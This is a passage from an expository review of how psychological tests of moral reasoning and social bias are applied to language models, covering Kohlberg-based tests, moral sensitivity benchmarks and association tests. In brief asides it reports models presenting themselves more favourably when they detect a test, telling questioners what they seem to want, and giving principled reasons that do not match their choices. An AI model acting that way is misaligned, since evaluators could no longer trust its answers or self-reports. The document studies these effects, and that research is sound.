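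This improves on questionnaire evidence because changing an internal representation of moral content predictably changes the models' answers. The answers are therefore unlikely to depend only on the form of the question or a preference for a particular option. Yu and colleagues also argue that the models do more than mimic moral language, and that the separate directions support moral foundations theory over the view that morality is all about harm. The second claim seems too strong. The researchers sorted the scenarios by foundation beforehand, and scenarios about flags, sex and injury differ in topic as well as in moral foundation. A model could represent those topics separately even if all its moral judgements were based on harm.

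A model can represent a value without holding it, just as a historian of religion may have a precise concept of ritual purity and no wish to observe it. Strengthening the care direction might make a model value care more, or it might make the topic of suffering more prominent, so that statements about suffering seem more important.

### What a high care score means

Suppose a model scores 4.5 out of 5 on care. The strongest case for taking this score at face value is that people attribute values to one another by noticing consistent patterns in what others say and do, and models show similar patterns. They score high on care in the questionnaire and judge cruelty severely in the vignettes, and an internal representation of care influences their answers. Changing a model's conduct can also change its score. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With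 Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that scores on the questionnaire's second version changed when researchers fine-tuned models into harmful behaviour, with care changing most. The weakness of this case is that a model can agree that compassion is a virtue without giving anything up, and the questionnaire never makes it choose between care and something else.

Alternatively, the score may reflect the training text. People in the United States and Norway already put care and fairness above the binding foundations, and base models distinguish the foundations before anyone trains them to be helpful. A model that can produce a purity score of 4.40 for one character and 1.02 for another has learned many moral outlooks from text, and its usual profile might be the most common of them. But a model that reproduced average opinion should score near the average person, and the models in the table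 exceed moderate Americans by 0.74 points on care and 0.99 on fairness. The vignette study also found larger gaps in more capable models. However, people may express more compassion in public writing than they would report on a questionnaire, and nobody has scored the training text itself for comparison.

The third possibility is that the model has learned which answers people approve of. Developers reward assistants for kind and inoffensive replies, and agreeing that one should care for people in pain is among the safest replies. GPT-4o mini gave care the highest possible score, 5.00. The vignette study found that models from the same developer tend to resemble one another, which fits with each company rewarding somewhat different answers. GPT-4 also described its personality more favourably when it could tell that it was taking a test, and there is no obvious reason why moral questionnaires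 would be different. A weakness of this explanation is that it has to refer to approval by developers and their raters, since many Americans also approve of loyalty and obedience, yet models rate breaches of them more leniently than the public does.

For now, the training text best explains why care and fairness score highest, and learning from approval may well explain why they score higher than in people. Neither explanation rules out that the model values care. Children also learn their values partly from text and approval, and those values become their own when they keep them after the approval stops. A researcher could test whether a model's values also persist by giving it the questionnaire with a note that the examiner admires toughness and finds compassion sentimental. If the care score collapsed, it would have been tracking approval. If it held, the researcher could next give the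 model a task in which helping someone means giving up part of its own goal.

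## Measuring moral reasoning and moral competence

A respondent can agree that compassion is a virtue without much thought, so a tester who wants to learn how the respondent reaches a moral verdict has to examine the reasons behind it. Psychologists have had tests for this since the mid-twentieth century, and the ones researchers now give to language models all derive from the work of the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg.

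### Kohlberg's six stages

Kohlberg asked people to resolve dilemmas and explain their answers. In the best-known dilemma, a woman is dying and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that could save her. He paid $200 for the ingredients and charges $2,000. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only $1,000, and the druggist refuses to wait for the rest. Should Heinz steal the drug? Kohlberg scored the explanations, not the yes-or-no answers. He sorted them into six stages and thought that people pass through the stages in order, though many never reach the last ones. The table gives a made-up explanation for each stage.

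| Stage | Level | What settles the question | A reason about Heinz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pre-conventional | Avoiding punishment | He would go to prison |
| 2 | Pre-conventional | One's own needs, favours returned | He needs his wife at home |
| 3 | Conventional | The approval of others | A good husband would do it |
| 4 | Conventional | Law and social order | Nobody could run a shop if theft were excusable |
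| 5 | Post-conventional | Fair agreements and rights, even against a law | The right to life outweighs the right to property |
| 6 | Post-conventional | Universal principles | One must save a life, whoever's it is |

### The Defining Issues Test

Interviews take time and trained judges to score, so in the 1970s James Rest turned the method into a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. Respondents read a dilemma and say what should happen, or that they can't decide. They then rate twelve considerations by importance and rank the top four. Most of the considerations represent one of Kohlberg's stages. A few are meaningless, and someone who rates those highly is probably not paying attention to what the items mean.

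The main result is the P-score, for principled reasoning. A post-conventional consideration (Stage 5 or 6) earns four points in first place, three in second, two in third and one in fourth, and the tester multiplies the total by ten. Suppose a respondent ranks these invented considerations about Heinz highest:

1. Whether the right to life outweighs the right to property (Stage 5)
2. Whether shops could survive if people ignored the law (Stage 4)
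3. What rule everyone could accept without knowing whether they would be Heinz, his wife or the druggist (Stage 6)
4. Whether Heinz's friends would think less of him for doing nothing (Stage 3)

Only the first and third considerations count toward the P-score, so it is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. Ranking the same four in reverse order would give 10 × (3 + 1) = 40. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024), which uses a multilingual version of the test, also reports scores for maintaining norms (Stage 4) and personal interest (Stages 2 and 3). In this example, those scores are 30 and 10.

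Ranking forces a respondent to choose between items, so a preference for high numbers does not raise the score. A preference for certain positions in the list can still distort it.

### The Moral Competence Test

Georg Lind, who also built on Kohlberg's work, designed the Moral Competence Test to measure whether people can appreciate a good argument for the side they oppose. The test has two dilemmas. In one, a doctor considers ending a patient's life, and in the other, two workers break the law to act against their company. Each dilemma comes with six arguments for the act and six against, with one argument on each side from each of Kohlberg's six stages. The respondent rates every argument from −4 (completely unacceptable) to +4 (completely acceptable).

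The resulting score, the C-index, is the percentage of the variation in a respondent's ratings that is associated with the arguments' stage. Someone who rates every argument for the doctor +3 and every argument against him −3, and does the same for the workers, scores zero, because their ratings depend only on which side an argument supports. Someone who rates both Stage 6 arguments high and both Stage 1 arguments low in each dilemma gets a high score. A general tendency to rate arguments as acceptable does not affect the score, because the index depends only on differences between ratings. Lind's "competence" is thus a kind of consistency, which is narrower than what philosophers mean by the word.

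In *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, Rashid, Skelly and colleagues (2024) ran the test 50 times on each of two versions of ChatGPT in mid-2023. The average C-index was 19.3 for version 3.5 and 29.0 for version 4. Lind classes scores of 10 to 29 as medium and scores above 30 as high. Version 4's ratings still favoured one side in the workers' dilemma. It gave an average rating of 3.70 to the Stage 3 argument against the workers, which appeals to other people's approval, and only 2.04 to the Stage 6 argument in their favour.

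The difference between the versions was statistically significant, but the calculation treats 50 runs of one program as 50 respondents. The C-index also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 points in both versions, so one run could fall into a different category from the next. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that Lind designed the test to compare groups, not to examine one participant repeatedly.

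### Early scores on the Defining Issues Test

Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, tested seven models on nine dilemmas, five of Rest's and four new ones. They shuffled the considerations and the answer options to produce 48 versions of each dilemma. PaLM-2 did not answer one dilemma, so the table compares the models on the other eight.

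| Respondent | Average P-score |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 31.3 |
| GPT-3 | 31.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.5 |
| ChatGPT, July 2023 | 51.6 |
| PaLM-2 | 52.2 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 52.9 |
| ChatGPT, December 2022 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4 | 58.8 |

In surveys of people, junior high school pupils score around 20, senior high school pupils around 30, college students and average adults 40 to 46, and graduate students 53 to 63. GPT-4 averaged 55.7 over all nine dilemmas, so Tanmay and colleagues placed it with the graduate students. The same comparison would place someone who ranks the statements at random with the senior high school pupils. GPT-3 came close to ranking at random, since it often picked the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 regardless of their content.

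The averages also hide large differences between dilemmas. Every model did poorly on two of Rest's dilemmas, one about reporting an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life, and one about hiring a member of a minority in a prejudiced community. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on a dilemma about censoring a student newspaper and badly on a new one about a teacher in India who must hide his meat-eating to rent a flat. If GPT-4 had reached a stage of moral development, one would expect more consistent scores. The researchers dropped a dilemma about a doctor and a suffering patient because most models would not answer it.

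*Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) reports a similar result for ChatGPT, which scored comparably to undergraduates on a simplified version of the test, and calls the evidence rudimentary.

Later models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers more to examine than a ranking. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for significantly longer about moral and cultural questions in English than in Chinese. Its answers also expressed different values in each language. A stage measured in one language may therefore not hold in another, just as the personality scores differed between English and German.

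### Had the models seen the test?

The Heinz dilemma has been in textbooks for decades, often with sample answers sorted by stage. A model trained on these textbooks may be able to identify which considerations count as advanced without being able to work out an unfamiliar case. Tanmay and colleagues wrote their four new dilemmas partly to prevent this. Models did well on some dilemmas and badly on others in both the old and new sets, so simple recall of Rest's scoring key cannot explain the whole pattern. But the new dilemmas still come with familiar kinds of considerations, such as appeals to human rights, which a model can recognise even when the story is new to it.

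New dilemmas also don't stay new for long. The one about the teacher in India appeared in 2023, and by 2025 another team was using it as one of its published cases and warning that models might have been trained on it.

### Choosing a good reason and producing one

The Defining Issues Test supplies the reasons, so respondents only have to pick them out, which is easier than thinking of them. Average adults give 40–46% of their ranking points to post-conventional considerations, yet Rashid and colleagues estimate that 20–25% of adults have reached the post-conventional level. The two figures measure different things, but they fit the idea that people can appreciate arguments they would not have produced.

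Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, tested the moral reasoning that models produce in their own words. They gave six well-known dilemmas, including Heinz and the trolley problem, to 13 models, from Ministral 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Each model answered each dilemma three times in each of three ways: directly, after step-by-step reasoning, and in the role of a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned each of the more than 600 answers to a stage of moral development.

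| Stage | Models' answers | Typical human distribution, according to Kasat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Post-conventional answers made up 86% of the models' total, compared with about 20% for people. Larger models tended to score higher, but all 13 averaged between 5.00 and 6.00. Scores did not differ significantly across the three ways of asking, and average stages for the six dilemmas ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61.

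Kasat and colleagues also compared the stage of each explanation with the stage that the recommended action seemed to fit. The two usually matched, but some models repeatedly gave Stage 5 or 6 explanations for choices that the researchers associate with Stage 3 or 4. They call this gap "moral decoupling", and it was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning. They suggest that training on human approval teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, and they call this "moral ventriloquism".

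The first half of that claim has good support, since even the smallest model talked about rights and principles. The second half is harder to establish from these data. Kohlberg assigned stages to reasons because people can reach the same choice at any stage. Someone may refuse to steal because they fear prison or because they respect a fair agreement, so calling the choice "Stage 4" already assumes a motive. The near-identical stages across dilemmas also do not show that the models ignored the details, because answers about stealing food and lying to a patient can both be Stage 5 and have little else in common.

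The comparisons also have problems. Kasat and colleagues cite the Moral Machine experiment as a source for the human distribution, but that experiment collected choices about self-driving cars and did not code anyone's reasoning by stage. The distribution's overall share of post-conventional reasoners is close to the one that Rashid and colleagues give, though. The judges were language models with training similar to that of the models they judged, and they may have favored familiar phrases. Kasat and colleagues concede this and recommend checking the codes against codes assigned by people. They also concede that Kohlberg's top stages resemble what developers reward in training, and offer a model trained mainly for programming as a partial control. That model used a sparser moral vocabulary, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same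 size from the same developer.

Harvard Kennedy School's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity* describes a related study in which leading models reported feeling conflicted over hard trade-offs and then made sweeping, decisive choices. People who feel torn also have to choose in the end, so this is less damning than it may sound. It would be more telling if a model that reported a close call kept choosing the same side after the balance of considerations had shifted.

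### What Kohlberg's critics object to

Critics have three main complaints about Kohlberg's theory. Cross-cultural psychologists argue that it treats Western individualism as the highest form of moral development, so people who put family or community first appear immature. Carol Gilligan and others argued that it undervalues care for particular people relative to abstract justice, and pointed out that Kohlberg had based it on interviews with boys and men. Haidt, whose moral foundations theory starts from quick intuitions, holds that people usually make moral judgements first and find reasons for them afterwards.

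The first two objections are serious for anyone who takes GPT-4's P-score of 56 as a sign that it reasons better than most adults. The score shows that GPT-4 favours one style of moral argument, and the critics dispute whether that style is better. Kasat and colleagues try to avoid the problem by using the stages only to compare distributions. Their comparison can work even if Stage 6 isn't the best, but it needs a sound human distribution, and norms from one culture would not provide that for all people.

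If Haidt is right that people also choose first and explain later, a model whose explanation did not produce its choice may be failing in the same way people ordinarily do. People's stated reasons would then need checking as much as a model's.

Even if Kohlberg was right about people, a model could reason well about morality without matching the human distribution of stages. Kasat and colleagues expected a model that really reasoned to move towards that distribution, with most answers at Stage 4. But models do not grow up, and a calculator can get sums right without first making a child's mistakes. A distribution unlike the human one shows that models acquired their moral language differently, but not how well they can use it.

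### Performance and competence

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence in AI models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, the paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model that had memorised an ethics column would do well on the problems in it but couldn't be relied on for new ones. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, for example if a hospital used it to help allocate organs.

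Haas and colleagues describe three challenges, one of which is that models may reproduce answers from their training text or give the answer the questioner seems to want. They propose testing models on new cases, such as one about artificial insemination in which the same man is a child's father and half-brother, because little has been published about such a family for a model to copy. Models are also brittle, and sometimes give opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form, so the researchers recommend repeating each case in several wordings and formats.

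Another challenge is that many considerations bear on a moral question at once. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want test cases whose details can be swapped, some morally relevant and some not. A competent model should change its verdict when the lie is for a surprise party, but not when the day changes from Monday to Tuesday. Testing only for stability would not show whether a model responds to relevant details, because a model that condemned every lie would also be stable.

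The last challenge is pluralism. Moral norms differ between cultures and between fields such as medicine and law, so a single answer key will not work for everyone. The roadmap offers no ready test for this and suggests an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

May does not think current models are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. Whether a model is competent depends partly on the definition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it however well they answer. The roadmap's definition is weaker, but has the advantage that experiments can test whether a model meets it.

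### Finding the morally relevant facts

Most written dilemmas state the relevant considerations on each side. In one published case, Emma, a technology reviewer, receives a product that may harm users. The question is whether she should criticise it and damage the company's reputation or stay silent to protect her relationship with the company.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether models can find such considerations themselves. They divided moral reasoning into five tasks: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighting them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching an overall conclusion, and saying what further information would help. Six models and a group of lay people did all five tasks for twelve published cases. About 590 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and picked the better one on each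 task. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task.

For a second experiment, the researchers took twelve unpublished cases, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant detail. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The day is warm, a train passes and dogs bark. There are boxes all over the floor, and the three children are thin and wear threadbare clothes with holes. A careful reader will worry about the children. Ethan rejects the home and tells his boss what he saw, but she tells him to keep it to himself.

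The table shows how often each model's list of relevant features would beat the lay person's, calculated from the estimates Kilov and colleagues report. A dash means the rate does not differ significantly from 50%.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
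| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Three of the six models now did worse than the lay people at identifying what mattered, and two did worse at weighting it. No model differed significantly from the lay people at giving reasons or drawing conclusions. Kilov and colleagues concluded that ordinary test cases overestimate models' moral reasoning because the relevant details are already picked out, which is the hardest part.

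The cause of the change is unclear. The second set of cases was new and noisier, so the models may have done worse because of the noise or because they could no longer rely on cases they had seen in training. The human answers also came from different people, and the researchers had selected the best answer to each case in both experiments. If the second set of human answers was stronger, the models would look worse even if they had not changed. Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment and did no better than the lay people on any task. Perhaps the selected lay answers were unusually good, or perhaps lay judges do not notice what a philosopher adds, in which case their preferences are a doubtful measure of moral reasoning.

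Seth Lazar, a philosopher on the team, now considers twelve cases too few. In the essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar points to a larger experiment with a more favourable result. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had eight recent models list the relevant features of 1,000 short cases, first without distractions and then with them. The distractions were irrelevant details, unrelated chat histories, or short emotional stories from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which had used them to test whether irrelevant moods sway models' moral judgements. A program compared the meaning of the two lists. Models often named more or fewer features after a distraction, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

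This method is easy to repeat because it needs no human judges or agreed answers. But it relies on earlier studies to show that models get the clean cases right, and a model that missed the same fact both with and without distractors would pass. The clean cases are also easier than Ethan's. The researchers generated them with a language model and favoured those with the clearest moral vocabulary, so the distractors surrounded facts that the wording already marked as moral. In Ethan's case, only the children's clothes and thinness hint at the problem. The newer experiment is good evidence that distractors alone no longer confuse strong models, but it does not test whether they can detect a moral problem that the wording does not label.

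Lazar also disputes the pessimistic reading of *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark that scores how models reason about cases as well as what they decide. Philosophers wrote detailed criteria for what a good analysis of each case should include, and the best models met roughly 60–70% of them by weight. No human took the same test, so it is hard to say whether that is a poor score. When Lazar's group asked models to write the criteria themselves, the result reached 89% by the benchmark's own scoring. The group also found some of the philosophers' criteria ambiguous, and models scored better once these were tightened. Lazar concludes that reasoning about single written cases is "either solved or solvable". Still, the gap between the two tasks suggests that models can list points a good analysis should contain but leave some of them out when asked to write one.

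### What 69 evaluations tested

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. The table gives some of their counts.

| What the evaluation did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked the model to justify its verdict | 33 |
| Judged the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
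| Used an established psychological test | 7 |
| Checked whether the model knew when it needed more information | 3 |
| Checked whether the justification had actually grounded the verdict | 0 |

Nearly all the papers used cases already reduced to the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information to search through. They recommend using more such material, for example logs of AI agents at work.

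Snoswell and colleagues also object to reference answers. Reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, as the graduate students did about Henry and the bully when Hartshorne and May needed a scoring key. Averaging such opinions can produce contradictory verdicts, even if each person's views are consistent. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they suggest asking whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can give adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Two models can then disagree about Heinz and both pass. Someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, but that is probably easier to agree on than a single right answer.

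The zero in the last row is the most serious gap, because the roadmap by Haas and colleagues uses grounding to separate competence from performance. A better-written explanation cannot fill this gap, since a model may produce a good explanation for a verdict it reached in some other way. Changing the facts of the story is a better test. If a model recommends that Ethan report the family because the children look underfed, its recommendation should weaken when the same story describes them as healthy and well dressed. If it still recommends a report, the children's condition was not its reason.

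## Measuring social bias with attitude scales and association tests

Psychologists measure prejudice by asking people whether they agree with statements about a group, or by inferring what people associate with the group from a task such as sorting words. Researchers have adapted both approaches for language models, and a model that looks unprejudiced when asked directly often looks prejudiced on an association test.

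### Asking for agreement

When Bogardus published his social distance scale in 1925, he could ask people directly whether they would accept Armenians as neighbours. By the late twentieth century, most Americans would have given the tolerant answer regardless of how they felt. So psychologists kept Likert's format, in which people rate how much they agree with statements, but looked for statements that people might endorse without thinking of themselves as prejudiced.

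In Peter Glick and Susan Fiske's Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (1996), respondents rate 22 statements from 0 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Eleven measure hostile sexism, for example "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men." The other eleven measure benevolent sexism, in which people praise women as pure but treat them as dependent on men. One example is the statement that men should cherish and protect women. The score for each kind of sexism is the average of its eleven answers. In the original version, three items of each kind are reverse-keyed, so response bias only partly cancels. A model that answers every item one point too high gains 8/11 − 3/11, or about 0.45 points, on each score.

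The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, which P. J. Henry and David Sears published in 2002, has eight questions. Symbolic racism is prejudice against Black people that rests on the belief that they violate traditional American values such as individualism and discipline. One item is the statement that Black people could be as well off as white people if they only tried harder. Most questions offer four numbered answers. The tester reverses the numbers where necessary so that a higher number means more racism, then averages them. Critics have long objected that someone who thinks everybody should get ahead by effort alone may agree with such items without disliking Black people.

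Jung and colleagues gave the racism and sexism scales to 17 models, with strict instructions to pick an option because models often refuse to answer the items. When they reworded the items, most models changed their answers about as often as a comparison group of 150 Americans. Reversing the order of the options had a much larger effect. After the reversal, Llama 3.1 8B repeated only 28% of its answers on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B repeated 19% on the sexism scale, barely more than the 17% expected from random picks among six options.

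Sexism and racism scores correlated at .47 across the 17 models, a moderate relationship similar to the one in people. This correlation could arise because both scales measure prejudice, or because some developers train their models more firmly than others to reject offensive statements. Models with lower scores did not write fairer reference letters or give fairer housing advice.

### Timing people's associations

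Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test in 1998 to measure associations that people may be unwilling or unable to report. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) used the test to study attitudes toward Straattaal, a way of speaking Dutch that borrows from the languages of migrant communities. For example, Straattaal speakers say "doekoe" for money.

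Participants sort words and names as fast as they can with two keys. In some blocks, Straattaal words share a key with names such as Mohamed and Fatma, while Standard Dutch words share the other key with names such as Thomas and Anne. In other blocks the names swap keys, so that "doekoe" goes with Thomas. People who associate Straattaal with migrants find this second arrangement harder and respond more slowly. The score is

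D = (average time in the mismatched blocks − average time in the matched blocks) ÷ standard deviation of all the times.

Someone who averages 750 milliseconds in the matched blocks and 900 in the mismatched ones, with a standard deviation of 300, gets a D of 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps people from getting high scores just because they are generally slow. The usual scoring rule also adds 600 milliseconds for each error and drops answers that took less than 400 milliseconds or more than ten seconds. D can range from −2 to 2, and the 83 Dutch participants averaged 0.99.

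Psychologists still dispute what the test shows about an individual. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at only about .5. It also predicts behaviour weakly. In 2009 Greenwald and colleagues found an average correlation of .24 between race versions of the test and measures of discrimination. Frederick Oswald and colleagues put it at about .15 in 2013. A 2019 analysis by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues, which covered behaviour towards many kinds of groups, found a correlation of about .10. The scores also don't agree closely with what people report. Among the Dutch participants, the correlation between D and direct ratings of how strongly they linked Straattaal to migrants was .19, which was not statistically significant.

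Low agreement with self-reports once seemed to show that the test uncovers hidden prejudice. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes an alternative view, which has gained support over the last decade, that people pick up associations from whatever occurs together in their surroundings. Someone who often sees news reports about Black suspects may sort "Black" and "crime" together quickly without believing that Black people are more criminal. This view extends easily to language models, since they learn from which words occur together.

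The timing is harder to carry over to models. A typical model does about the same amount of computation for each token whether or not the token fits a stereotype. The delay a user notices depends on the length of the text and the server load. Researchers therefore need to measure something else in association tests for models.

### Comparing word embeddings

In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan replaced reaction time with the similarity between word embeddings. A word's embedding is a list of numbers that a program calculates from the contexts in which the word appears, so words with similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

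Their Word Embedding Association Test compares two sets of target words with two sets of attribute words. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) illustrates it with engineers and programmers against nurses and teachers as targets, and male against female words as attributes. For each target word w, the tester calculates

s(w) = average cosine with the male words − average cosine with the female words.

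The effect size for the whole test is

d = (average s in the first target set − average s in the second) ÷ standard deviation of s across all target words.

The table works through an example with invented similarities.

| Target word | Similarity to "he", "man" | Similarity to "she", "woman" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | .42 | .30 | +.12 |
| programmer | .36 | .32 | +.04 |
| teacher | .35 | .33 | +.02 |
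| nurse | .28 | .46 | −.18 |

The average s is .08 for the first two words and −.08 for the last two. The standard deviation of the four values is .11, so d = .16 ÷ .11 ≈ 1.45, out of a maximum of 2. To check whether chance could produce such a result, the tester regroups the target words in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Here there are only six groupings, and the real one gives the largest difference. That would happen by chance one time in six, so four words are too few to rule out chance, despite the large effect size. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 groupings.

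Caliskan and colleagues reproduced in word embeddings ten associations known from studies of people, including flowers with pleasantness and men with careers. For men and careers, they found an effect size of 1.81 in the embeddings, compared with 0.72 in people. The first figure is relative to the spread across words and the second to the spread across participants, so the difference does not show that the embeddings were more sexist than people.

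*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the test measures a mixture of explicit and implicit bias. Writers state some stereotypes on purpose and express others unintentionally through their choice of words, and embeddings reflect both. The objection seems right, because the test measures associations in text, and calling them implicit adds a claim about the writers that embeddings cannot support.

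Later models complicated the method because they compute a different embedding for the same word in each sentence. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) adapted the method to models such as BERT and GPT-2 and ran 92 tests, mostly on gender and race. A newer measure, *RPAM* (2026), found every human association it tested for in GPT-2 and two versions of Mistral. But companies rarely give outsiders access to the embeddings in their commercial models, and an association in an embedding may not appear in what the model writes.

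### Asking a model to pair words

The most widely copied association test for current models needs only a prompt. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the LLM Word Association Test, which they designed for models that pass direct tests of bias. They give the model a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and ask it to write one label after each word. GPT-4 is one model that did well on direct tests. It largely refused to agree with stereotypical statements, and when a question gave too little information to tell which of two people it described, it said so in 98% of cases.

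The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype and 0 means no tendency either way. In one of GPT-4's answers, five of seven science subjects went to "boy" and five of seven humanities subjects to "girl", which gives

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ .43.

GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words on a list and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gave it a score of 1.

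The scoring rule has two versions. The calculation above divides by the number of words in each category, but the formula Bai and colleagues print divides by the number of words each label received. Suppose Julia gets three of seven wedding words and one of seven office words, and Ben gets the rest. The first method gives 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = .29, and the printed formula gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = .35. The first method, which Apsel and Jones also use, has the advantage of giving 0 to a model that writes the same name after every word. The printed formula would require dividing by zero in that case.

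Bai and colleagues used 33,600 prompts to test eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found consistent associations for 19 of the 21, strongest for race, but none for Asian or Hispanic names. Since all the responses come from only eight models, the size of the scores matters more than their statistical significance. Larger models tended to have higher scores, which may mean they have learned stereotypes in more detail.

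### From word pairs to decisions

Associations matter most if they affect decisions, so Bai and colleagues built a decision task to match each word test. In one task, the model invented profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then said which should lead a workshop on weddings and which on management. In another, it assigned a Black and a White candidate to a secretarial and an executive job. Decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group more often than the 50% expected by chance, again for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the effect was weaker than in the word tests. Models refused about 20% of the decisions but none of the word pairings.

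Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do the association and decision tasks in the same prompt to see whether its associations predicted its decisions. A one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If GPT-4 discriminated half the time at a score of 0, it would do so about 73% of the time at a score of 1. Similarity scores from OpenAI's embedding models predicted GPT-4's decisions less well.

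The design made prediction easier, so the test's apparent large advantage over the human version may be overstated. GPT-4 had just written "Ben" after "management" when it chose who should run the management workshop, and models tend to stay consistent with what is already in the conversation. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the word tests, which may limit how well the result applies to ordinary use. When GPT-4 considered one person at a time, it discriminated less, and it usually agreed that female students should study science.

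The model cannot answer "neither" in either task. The prompt gives it no reason to prefer Ben or Julia for "management" except the stereotype, so a high score may show only that the model uses the one clue it has. But people who ask a model to rank job applicants also leave out information, and a model that filled those gaps with stereotypes would do harm.

### Replications and prompt wording

Several teams have since repeated the word test with other groups and models. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models in English and Spanish. None showed bias when asked directly, but on the word test, most scores in both languages showed a tendency to pair negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender".

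In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 24 sets of medical stereotypes. The average score was .38, with .61 for race and .56 for socioeconomic status. DeepSeek-Chat averaged .47 and the very small Qwen3-0.6B averaged .22, which fits the earlier finding about size. Individual responses varied widely, with a standard deviation of .71, so many must have gone against the stereotype.

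Oldenhof and colleagues gave seven models a Dutch version with 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Association of Straattaal with migrants' names |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | .87 |
| GPT-5.1 | .80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .67 |
| GPT-5 mini | .55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | .48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .41 |
| Qwen3 30B | .05 |

These scores depended heavily on the prompt. Stating which words were Straattaal and which names suggested a migration background raised them by .36 on average, and telling the model to answer as a Straattaal speaker lowered them. Unlike the day-to-day variation in a person's scores on the human test, these differences between prompts do not average out over repeated runs.

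*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) stays closer to the original test by giving models a sorting task with right answers. A model might see the word "salary" and choose between "Male + Career" and "Female + Family" or, in the mismatched condition, between "Female + Career" and "Male + Family". The correct answer is always the pairing that contains the word's category, so a stereotype shows up as extra errors in the mismatched condition. Cohen and Kincaid analyse refusals separately, because counting a refusal as an error could create an apparent stereotype or hide a real one.

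All three models gave usable answers more than 98% of the time. On careers and family, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower in the mismatched condition, or about seven more errors in 80 words. The difference was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, which was indistinguishable from zero. Cohen and Kincaid did not vary the prompt's wording, so it is unclear how stable these differences are.

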